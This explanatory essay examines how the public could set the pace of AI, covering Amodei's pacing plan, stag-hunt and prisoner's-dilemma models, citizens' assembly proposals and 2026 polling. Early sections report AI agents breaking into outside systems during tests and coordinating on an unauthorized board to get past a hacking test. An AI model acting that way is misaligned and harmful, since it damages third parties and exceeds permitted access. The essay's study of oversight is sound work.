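# Letting the public set the pace of AI: how collective preferences could be measured, combined and enforced

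## What it means for the public to set the pace of AI

Public control over the pace of AI is the idea that ordinary people, and not only the companies that build AI systems or the officials who oversee them, should decide how fast the technology moves. "Pace" can mean the pace of development, which is how fast AI capabilities grow, or the pace of deployment, which is how fast companies release AI and people adopt it. Versions of the idea range from an opinion poll that legislators may heed or ignore to a vote that binds companies. All of them require someone to find out what people want, combine their answers into one, and make AI companies act on the result.

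The question became pressing in 2026, when the leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) said publicly that their own work was moving too fast.

### July to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside computer systems during their developers' tests. The largest case involved OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The research institute METR investigated and found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board while trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

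Other companies had similar cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. A fourth case became public on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first automated search, of 141,000 test transcripts, had missed it, and that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents run by Meta also intruded on an outside system.

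On 28 July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They worried that once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing this automated research. They wanted to be able to slow down if that ever became necessary, but did not yet ask for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

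Six weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) did call for slowing the growth of capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei granted that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

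"Pacing" in the essay does not mean a halt. Companies would go on training models, but would take enough time to align them (to get them to behave as intended) and to safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The current ones, he argued, are worth an extra year or two of study. His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

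1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

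Amodei added that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation. This concession is limited, because it gives society a say over the use of AI rather than its pace, and none of the three steps, as he lists them, includes a vote, a survey or an assembly. The second step, "Democratic Coordination", refers to coordination among companies based in democracies.

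His rivals agreed within hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that Altman had already spoken in July of a "need" to slow AI.

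President Donald Trump refused the next day. He called the warnings exaggerated and said of the contest with China that "whoever wins AI, wins" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). A day later he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Congress offered no alternative, and Garekar described it as divided and inactive on AI regulation (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). Most Americans were telling pollsters that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but they had no obvious way to put that preference into effect.

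### Four different speeds, and who controls them

People who say that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of a lab's next model, a chatbot in their child's classroom, or a data center being built near their town. Polls also ask about different things. In the surveys that Hendrix collected, Fox News asked about the "use" of AI, AP-NORC asked whether the technology was "developing" too fast, and CBS News and YouGov asked about the speed of "research and development". A respondent could answer each question differently without contradicting themselves.

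The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives a legal example. Making the next version of a language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think most advances in generative AI so far count as invention, with diffusion still far off. If so, development can be fast while deployment is slow. A slightly different division is more useful for public control because it is based on who decides: the growth of capabilities in training, the release of models, adoption, and the construction of data centres.

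AI developers control how fast capabilities grow. No US authority has to approve a training run, and David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He has a point legally, and Altman partly conceded it when he said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But a company controls only its own speed, so Sacks is wrong, or at least too quick, about frontier AI as a whole. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by holding back together, yet each does better by pressing on whatever the others do. A laboratory that slowed alone would lose customers and investors while its rivals kept advancing.

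Developers also decide when to release their models, though the US government has begun to scrutinize those models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Government agencies measure a model's hacking ability against a classified threshold. If the model passes it, the government asks a participating developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. Mingyan Liu objects, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework in August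 but had still not published it by 10 September, so the public could hardly use it to set the pace of AI.

Amodei had asked for more than this in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules based on aviation regulation, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models. Even that power would mainly affect deployment. A company barred from releasing a model could still train it, test it and use it in-house, and the July break-ins happened during tests.

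Nobody controls the speed of adoption as a whole. Employers, school boards, hospitals and households each make their own choice, and regulators affect it one sector at a time. Amodei wants less delay in adoption. In the June essay he worries that drug regulators, who typically take seven or eight years over a candidate drug, will hold back the medical benefits of AI. The same person can therefore want slower training and faster use, and a single question about "AI" cannot record both preferences.

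Residents have the most direct influence over AI through data centres, since a developer usually needs local permits and a connection to the power grid. Data centres house the computers that train models and run them for users, so blocking enough of them would eventually slow both development and deployment. The reasons for opposition are harder to tell, because a neighbour who votes against a data centre may be objecting to AI or only to the electricity bill. Amodei reads the hostility as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI, though he runs a company that needs data centres and so has a motive to read it that way.

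### From many answers to one limit

Suppose the tenants of five flats must agree on when music has to stop at night. Someone asks each tenant in writing, "What is the latest hour at which you would accept music?" This is elicitation, which means drawing out and recording people's preferences. The wording matters, because "Is noise a problem here?" would have produced complaints without establishing a time.

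The tenants write 9 p.m., 10 p.m., 11 p.m., midnight and 2 a.m. on their slips. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns such a set of preferences into one collective result. The tenants could take the middle answer, 11 p.m., or the average, 11:12 p.m. If the tenant who wrote 2 a.m. had written 4 a.m. instead, the average would move to 11:36 p.m., but the middle answer would stay the same. The choice of rule therefore affects both the outcome and what people gain by exaggerating.

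Suppose the residents choose 11, though the night owl wanted three hours more. A decision is legitimate if the people subject to it have reason to accept it, even when they disagree with it. The night owl has such a reason if every flat got a slip and everyone knew beforehand the rule for combining the answers. If the caretaker skipped the ground floor, or picked the rule after reading the answers, the night owl has much less reason to accept the result.

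A public decision on the pace of AI would run through the same stages and a few more. Someone asks people what they want, which yields a preference signal, meaning any measured expression of what a group wants, such as a poll result or a vote. An aggregation rule combines the answers. Somebody then has to convert a preference like "slow down" into a limit that an inspector can check, such as a waiting period before release or one of the speed limits that AI companies have themselves proposed. The tenants could skip this step because "eleven o'clock" is already a rule. Finally, someone has to enforce the limit. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could see whether a company was keeping to it, but that would not by itself give them the power to stop a training run.

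Finally, someone has to ask the public again as the models and the evidence about their risks change. In the June essay, Amodei complains that AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the years it takes Congress to act. A public verdict that took as long to collect and apply would govern models that nobody used any more. But a process that moves too fast would leave people too little time to learn what they are deciding about.

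### What the answer "too fast" contains

Someone who says that AI is moving too fast is expressing both a belief about how large the risk is and a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits. If *r* is the risk that a person believes the current pace carries, and *t* is the most they would tolerate, they will say "too fast" whenever *r* > *t*.

Two hypothetical respondents, Anna and Ben, both say that AI is moving "too fast". Anna believes the present pace carries a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, and would accept 1 in 1,000. Ben believes the chance is only 1 in 5,000, but would accept no more than 1 in 10,000. If an inspection they both trust then put the annual risk at 1 in 2,000, Anna should be satisfied, because that is half the risk she tolerates, while Ben should be more worried than before. A pollster who had recorded only their answers could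 not have predicted this split.

The arguments of September 2026 mix the two parts in the same way. Trump was disputing *r* when he said the warnings concerned things that would not happen. He was expressing part of *t* when he put staying ahead of China first, because that is a goal he would take risks for. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, addressed only *t* when he told reporters, in the ABC News story, that "we don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures". Amodei recalls in his September essay that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. A person with that history may reasonably accept more risk for faster medicine than someone in good health would.

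Laboratories and their evaluators know things about *r* that the public does not. Sacks admitted as much to Altman and Amodei: "I don't see what you see in the lab." Laboratories and evaluators have no such advantage on *t*, since knowing how a model works does not tell anyone how much danger other people ought to bear. A sensible starting point is for experts to estimate the risk and the public to set the tolerance. But experts disagree widely about the risk, and some of them work for companies that profit from a low estimate, so people deciding how far to trust an estimate will also have to judge who made it.

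A person's preference, even when stated clearly, can differ from her interest and from her informed judgement. For example, a hospital clerk may prefer slower AI development because she fears that software will take her job. Her interest is whatever would in fact make her life go better, and she can be wrong about it. Perhaps her job is safe, and faster AI research would lead to a drug that she will need in ten years. Her informed judgement is what she would conclude after hearing the evidence, questioning people on several sides and thinking it over, and it might confirm or reverse her preference.

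An ordinary poll records preferences. No survey can measure the public's interests, so a president or a chief executive can claim to serve them while overriding what the public says it wants, and such claims are hard to check. Informed judgement takes time and a setting designed for it. The setting most often suggested is a citizens' assembly, in which residents chosen by lottery hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang have proposed one for AI. Its members would know far more than poll respondents do, but by the end they would no longer think quite like the millions of people who hadn't heard the evidence and would still be bound by the decision.

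## Proposals to give the public control over the pace

Landemore and Tang published their proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei's essay. They argue that the race would continue even if the chief executives agreed to slow down, because the companies are not the only ones racing.

### Two races, one inside the other

The American laboratories compete with each other, and the United States competes with China. Washington and Beijing each fear that holding back would give the other a strategic advantage. Their rivalry also helps sustain the race between the laboratories. According to Landemore and Tang, "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American labs and officials use against binding rules at home. Trump gave a version of it the day after Amodei's essay. If the two governments stopped racing, the laboratories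 would lose their best argument against such rules.

Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a "stag hunt" than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is what commentators, including Axios, often call this kind of race. The stag hunt is named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag, which would feed them all for days, only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter goes after it only when he stops trusting the others to stay.

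The stag stands for a frontier that moves slowly enough for people to make it safe, and the hare for the lead that one laboratory or country can take by racing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma the players need somebody to punish cheats, whereas in a stag hunt they only need to believe that the others will stay put, and it helps if they can see them doing so. Landemore and Tang conclude that slowing AI requires assurance, which they break down into verification and a witness whom all sides find credible, and does not require a single world power to take charge.

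### When a witness is enough

Whether they are right depends on what each side gains by racing alone. The table gives made-up payoffs for two laboratories, A and B, which could equally be two governments.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose A thinks B will pace with probability *p*. If A paces, its expected payoff is 4*p*, since it gets nothing when B races. If A races, its expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better only when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3.

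A laboratory may prefer that both it and its rival slow down, but if it is only 60 per cent sure that the rival will, it will race, because racing has the higher expected payoff (2.6 against 2.4). At 80 per cent, slowing down has the higher payoff (3.2 against 2.8). A witness who raised the laboratory's confidence from 60 to 80 per cent would therefore change its decision without threatening anyone. Landemore and Tang rely on this effect.

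If the lone racer's payoff is 5 instead of 3, racing brings A an expected 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pacing however much A trusts B. Even if A were certain that B would pace, it would race to get 5 instead of 4. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a witness alone doesn't help here because A isn't racing out of distrust.

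The change from one game to the other is gradual. If the lone racer gets *x*, pacing is better for A only when *p* > 2/(6 − *x*). The trust required rises from 67 per cent at *x* = 3 to 80 per cent at *x* = 3.5. At *x* = 4, A is indifferent between pacing and racing even with complete trust.

So the argument depends on how much a lead is worth and how risky it is. Landemore and Tang think that even the leader would do better to slow down with the others than to hold a temporary and possibly ruinous advantage. Someone who thinks, like Trump, that "whoever wins AI, wins" does not expect the lead to be temporary. Suppose a lead is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. Its expected value falls below 4 only if the chance of disaster is above one in five. Two governments could estimate the danger of the same lead differently and so be playing different games, in which case only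 one of them would respond to reassurance.

Tang's own *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), written the week before, sounds closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Tang warned that under voluntary pledges "whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead", and compared AI with the hole in the ozone layer. According to Tang, investors made managers switch refrigerants only once the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, had set an end date. Tang concluded that breaking the deadlock takes shared rules as well as conscience.

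The two positions can be combined. If a lone racer loses 2 points for breaking a shared rule, its payoff falls from 5 back to 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt again. The witness is then useful, because someone has to notice a breach before anyone can penalize it.

Rivals could also penalize a cheater themselves, by racing too. If a lone racer's payoff is 5, then compared with pacing, A gains one point for each month it races undetected and loses two for each later month in which everybody races. If rivals detected the cheating quickly, A would lose more than it gained, unless a short head start were enough to win for good.

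### Who could be the witness

Landemore and Tang think verification has begun with the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. But the laboratories hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have little reason to trust the evaluators' reports, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the frontier laboratories and national governments.

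Tang has experience of a smaller public deliberation. In 2024, organisers in Taiwan texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent AI-generated advertisements, then chose a representative group of 447 people to deliberate at tables of ten, according to SayIt, a public archive of speeches.

An assembly that "sets the pace" decides how much risk to accept, while one that acts as a witness has to establish whether a laboratory trained a model it had promised not to train. People chosen by lottery cannot determine this by inspecting a computer cluster, so they too would have to rely on evaluators. The assembly could still remove the conflict of interest that Landemore and Tang object to if it, rather than the companies, appointed the evaluators and set the thresholds.

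Independence from governments is harder to secure. About one in six members of an assembly that mirrored the world's population would come from China, and organisers would probably need Beijing's consent to recruit them, or to protect them if they criticised a Chinese laboratory. The evaluators would need the same consent to enter the laboratory. A government that distrusts the exercise could therefore block it before it produced the assurance meant to overcome that distrust.

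The assembly would set different speeds for different kinds of AI. In a Japanese television interview summarised in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (SayIt, 2026), Tang said that AI tools vary as much as means of transport do, "from bicycles to rockets". Tang said that translation is known to be safe and should keep accelerating, and that computing power should be redirected from poorly understood kinds of AI to safe ones. This is more attractive than slowing everything equally, but harder to apply to frontier AI, because the same general-purpose model can translate a letter and break into a server.

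### Four degrees of public power

Austin, in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), complained in October that a handful of executives and officials were making the decisions in backroom meetings, and that few of their critics had set out a clear democratic alternative. Several people have at least sketched one. Their sketches differ most in how much power they would give the public, which can come in four degrees:

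1. Advice. The public says what it wants, and companies or governments decide what to do about it.
2. Veto. Some step cannot go ahead until the public agrees to it.
3. Boundaries. The public sets limits, and companies go as fast as they like within them.
4. Direct choice of speed. The public picks the pace, for instance a minimum gap of six months between one frontier model and the next, and others carry out the decision.

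*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out a scale, the "Democracy Levels", with milestones that an organisation can use to judge how democratic its decisions about AI are. A decision could rank high on this scale without affecting the pace of AI. For example, a company might let a perfectly representative assembly decide how its chatbot discusses religion.

### Advice from the whole world

In August 2026, a month before her essay with Tang, Landemore published a plan for a worldwide consultation in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She had already argued for choosing citizens by lottery in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), written with Andrew Sorota and Tang. Given a few years, she would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly and, ideally, local referendums. But she doubts there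 is time for this, so she proposes three tiers that work at different speeds.

The fastest tier would use the chatbots that people already have. OpenAI and Meta each report about a billion monthly users, and Google reports more than 900 million for Gemini. The companies would ask all these users what they want AI to do for them, what nobody should ever allow it to do, and who should govern it. AI models would then turn the answers into a short draft "constitution" for AI within months. The organisers could break the results down by region, so that averaging did not hide differences such as an Indian or African emphasis on development and Western worries about privacy.

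In the middle tier, people would test and partly rewrite the draft in live online discussions facilitated by AI systems. The slowest tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a final global assembly convened by the United Nations, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. If time ran out, the world would still have the first draft.

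Landemore acknowledges that draft's weaknesses. Chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, and the models that summarise their views are also biased. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 frontier models with a values survey covering 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion. This comparison is less reassuring than she intends, because those corrections took generations and she proposes the quick draft because AI may not allow that long. The companies that ran the consultation would also have a stake in any answer about how fast they should go.

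The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She concedes that many of the declaration's signatories violate it daily, but hopes that those who refused to take part in her plan would face consequences, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable chip-supply arrangements. Her plan therefore amounts to advice, though on a scale that would make it awkward to ignore. It also has little to do with the speed of development, because her sample questions are about what AI is for and who should govern it. Participants who wanted slower development would have to raise it themselves.

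Parts of the slowest tier already exist. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. It began with climate change, and its organisers planned to turn to AI in early 2026. A related campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, aims to make such deliberation central to international AI governance. In September 2026 it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, so its organisers were still some way from advising anyone about frontier models.

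### A ban that the public could keep in place

The Statement on Superintelligence would give the public a veto over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with the risks of AI, published the statement in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.

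These conditions separate the two judgments behind the answer "too fast". Scientists would judge the size of the risk, and the public would judge whether to accept it. Lifting the ban would require both groups to agree, so it would stay if scientists declared superintelligence safe but the public still did not want it. The ban would also stay if nobody consulted the public, so people would not have to organise to keep it. Under Landemore's plan, by contrast, the companies carry on unless someone persuades them to stop.

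The statement sets the speed of superintelligence development at zero but leaves everything short of that unrestricted, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Its two conditions take up a single sentence, which does not define "strong" or specify whose buy-in counts. If 65 per cent of people worldwide favoured going ahead but only 30 per cent of Europeans did, a worldwide majority rule would lift the ban, while a rule requiring a majority on every continent would keep it. The vague condition probably made the statement easier for many people to sign, but anyone applying it would first have to choose a rule.

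### Limits set in advance

In *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, One Project proposes a more powerful institution. One Project is an organisation co-founded by Justin Rosenstein, who also co-founded the software company Asana. Its Global AI Assembly (GAIA) would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies would decide on goals and "red lines", such as which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards companies must have. A technical body, answerable to the assemblies, would turn these into enforceable standards. Local assemblies would deal with local questions, such as whether a town accepts a data centre.

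One Project sees the race as a "multipolar trap", in which each company speeds up because somebody else will if it does not. It wants binding rules, while Landemore and Tang think they can manage without coercion, because the two camps make different guesses about the payoff from racing alone. One Project also says that GAIA could work without China if the democracies that control the supply of advanced chips act together. Withholding chips would reduce the payoff from racing alone for a country outside the scheme, by an amount that depends on how well that country can make its own. But a government that expected its rival to catch up anyway would still be tempted to race.

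GAIA is mainly a scheme for making rules, and its assemblies would not choose a rate of progress. One Project accepts that the scheme would slow "reckless development" and says this is partly the point. It also argues that an assembly can produce policy in weeks, faster than most legislatures. That may be true of a single recommendation, but setting up the international body that would put it into force would surely take far longer.

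A different list of limits comes from Xiyue, in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026). Xiyue separates four tasks that people often lump together as AI governance:

- Deciding what society values and how much risk it will bear. Xiyue thinks assemblies suit this task very well, because it calls for slow reflection and not for a technical diagnosis. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete policies, is the main example.
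- Diagnosing a technical incident. This needs specialists who can work fast, and sharing the details with a large group could itself be dangerous, so an assembly should stay out of it.
- Responding to an emergency. Officials have to act quickly, but an assembly can settle beforehand what they may and may not do.
- Reviewing conduct afterwards. An assembly can judge whether the institutions kept to the values and limits it had set.

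The July break-ins show how this might work. Suppose an assembly had decided in the spring that a laboratory must disconnect its agents at the first sign that they had left a test environment, and not restart them until an outside evaluator had explained the cause. In July the engineers would have applied the rule without asking anyone. Evaluators would have worked out what happened, and in the autumn the assembly would have reconvened to decide whether the company had obeyed.

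Laypeople need neither speed nor expertise under this division of labour, which answers the common complaint that they are too slow and too ignorant to govern AI. But a limit takes effect only when somebody notices that a company has crossed it. Anthropic's first search of its own test transcripts missed one of its four incidents. A limit that depended on such a search could fail even if nobody lied, and the assembly reviewing the case would see only what the specialists had found. The assembly would need its own evaluators, or at least the right to demand a second search.

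Under Xiyue's scheme, the assembly could limit the pace of development by the same procedure it uses to adopt safety rules, such as a rule about disconnecting agents. For example, it could bar all companies from training a larger model until evaluators have explained the last serious incident.

By contrast, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes letting the public set limits on how AI behaves but not on how fast it advances. Some AI companies train their models on a "constitution", a document setting out the values they should follow. Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, chosen by lottery to represent the country. They would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI.

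The council would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by laboratories, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would test how models trained on each candidate behave. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three chosen constitutions, but other companies could ignore them. Frazier expects few companies to give up these contracts and thinks large private customers would also come to prefer the approved models.

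This is one of the most detailed proposals, and perhaps the easiest to try, because a government can attach conditions to what it buys without first reaching an agreement with China. But a company could adopt an approved constitution and still double the speed of its research the next day. If new capabilities made the constitution inadequate, the Center could call the council back to amend it, but the council would still be adjusting to a pace that others had set.

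### Choosing the speed itself

The title of Landemore and Tang's essay promises that the people would directly choose the pace of frontier AI. Because they reject coercion as the way out of the race, the choice would take effect only if laboratories and governments preferred to follow it. This could be enough if the race is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. The players would still have to agree on a speed, and they may accept one chosen by an assembly that gains nothing from racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the assembly's chosen speed would only be advice, because each player would do better by racing whatever the others did.

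One Project proposes that the public own a governing share of every AI company above a certain size, and exercise it through participatory bodies independent of the government of the day. This would be another route to direct choice, though One Project does not present it as one, because owners with a governing share could tell a company to train more slowly without passing any law. But a publicly owned laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind, so the public would have to own most of the frontier before its vote could set the pace. As an owner, the public would also profit from speed, particularly if AI's gains paid for a public dividend, as One Project also proposes. One Project does not want to put AI policy to a popular vote, and would use referendums only to ratify what deliberating citizens had already worked out.

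| Proposal | Who speaks for the public | Degree of power | Speed or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore's three tiers | Chatbot users, then online groups, then assemblies and referendums | Advice | Rules and purposes |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Unspecified | Veto, shared with scientists | Speed of development, for superintelligence only |
| One Project's GAIA | Citizens' assemblies at several levels | Boundaries, and possibly direct choice through ownership | Mostly rules |
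| Xiyue's bounded role | A citizens' assembly, before and after events | Boundaries | Rules, or speed if the assembly so decides |
| Frazier's council | 100 Americans chosen by lottery | Boundaries, for firms that want federal contracts | Rules only |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | An assembly that represents humanity | Direct choice, without coercion | Speed of frontier AI |

Rules can slow AI down even when nobody designed them to. If an assembly requires a safety test that takes three months, every new model arrives at least three months later than it might have. But once AI systems can run the same test in three days, the delay almost disappears, even though nobody has voted to go faster. People who care about the pace itself, and not only about the safeguards, would have to set a delay that doesn't shrink as laboratories get faster, such as a waiting period of a fixed number of months.

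## What polls say about the speed of AI

Citizens' assemblies on the pace of AI are mostly still at the planning stage, but pollsters have been asking Americans about it all year. In October Hendrix compiled five national polls from 2026. In each, a majority said AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, and no more than 8 per cent wanted AI to go faster. The ± figures in the table are margins of error, which show how far off a result could be just from interviewing a sample instead of the whole country.

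| Pollster | Question | Sample | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 points | 2–5 October | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1%, don't know 7% |
| AP-NORC | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right? | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | 24–28 September | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
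| Quinnipiac | What should US companies do about "developing powerful AI systems"? (The options to stop and to slow down both end "until their safety can be evaluated".) | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | 24–27 September | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5%, no answer 4% |
| CBS News/YouGov | What should US companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | 16–18 September | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
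| Fox News | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | 23–26 January | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6%, don't know 1% |

AP-NORC is a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Labow (2026) notes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that it used a probability panel, whose members NORC recruits by random selection. YouGov's respondents sign up for its panel themselves. Both methods produce a majority, so the result is unlikely to be caused by who volunteers for surveys.

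The size of the majority is much less certain. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 63 per cent of 5,119 adults surveyed in February said AI was moving too fast. The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57 per cent in January, and *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll in which only half of voters agreed. Chance and timing explain some of this spread, but a good deal of it comes from differences in the questions.

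### The gap between Quinnipiac and CBS

In mid-September, 55 per cent of respondents in a CBS poll wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. About a week later, 77 per cent did in a Quinnipiac poll. The 22-point gap is too large to be due to chance, since it is about five times the margin of error for the difference between the two polls. That margin is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, √(3.5² + 2.5²), or about 4.3 points.

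Most of the gap comes from the most drastic answer, "stop", which rose from 12 to 30 per cent, while "slow down" rose only from 43 to 47. The share content with the current pace fell from 37 per cent to 14. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) said in its headline that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it", a description that fits the Quinnipiac figures less well.

The most likely cause of the difference is the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" in Quinnipiac's question. People who told CBS "stop" were choosing an end to AI development with no date or conditions, while those who told Quinnipiac "stop" were choosing a pause until someone could test the systems. Many people might accept the pause but reject the unconditional end. The phrase also suggests that nobody can evaluate the systems' safety today, which makes "current pace" look like continuing anyway. Quinnipiac's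 wording may have revealed a conditional preference that CBS missed, encouraged people to form one, or both.

Two separate polls cannot settle this, because they differ in other ways too. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which may make people think of rogue agents, whereas "research and development" also covers AI that looks for new drugs. The pollsters also recruited different people by different methods. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents to the same survey were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If the interviewers asked about human survival before pace, respondents may have had extinction in mind when they answered the question about pace.

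A change in opinion over one week is the weakest explanation. Answers to YouGov's own question on speed moved by only 6 points between June and October, even though that period included the break-ins, Amodei's call for a slowdown and Trump's refusal.

A pollster could test the phrase's effect cheaply by splitting one sample at random and including the phrase in the question for only half of it. With 1,000 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4.4 points, so a gap near 22 points would have to come from the phrase. In a second random split, the pollster could swap "powerful AI systems" for "research and development".

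AP-NORC interviewed people on almost the same days as Quinnipiac, and 64 per cent of its respondents said AI development was too fast. If both samples were accurate, at least 13 per cent of adults would back slowing or stopping development until someone can check the systems, yet would not say that it is too fast. Those views can be consistent. A driver can think 50 miles an hour is a reasonable speed and still want to pull over until a mechanic has checked the brakes.

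The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked 2,000 Americans about an immediate pause until safety is *proven*, and just under two-thirds were in favour. Proof is a harder condition to meet than evaluation, because an evaluation can be completed even if its result is bad.

### Answers that respondents could not give

Some polls don't include the current pace as an option. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), respondents chose between companies creating AI slowly and getting it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and developing it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. The slower option got 77% and the faster one 23%. The result doesn't show which option people chose if they thought the present speed was fine.

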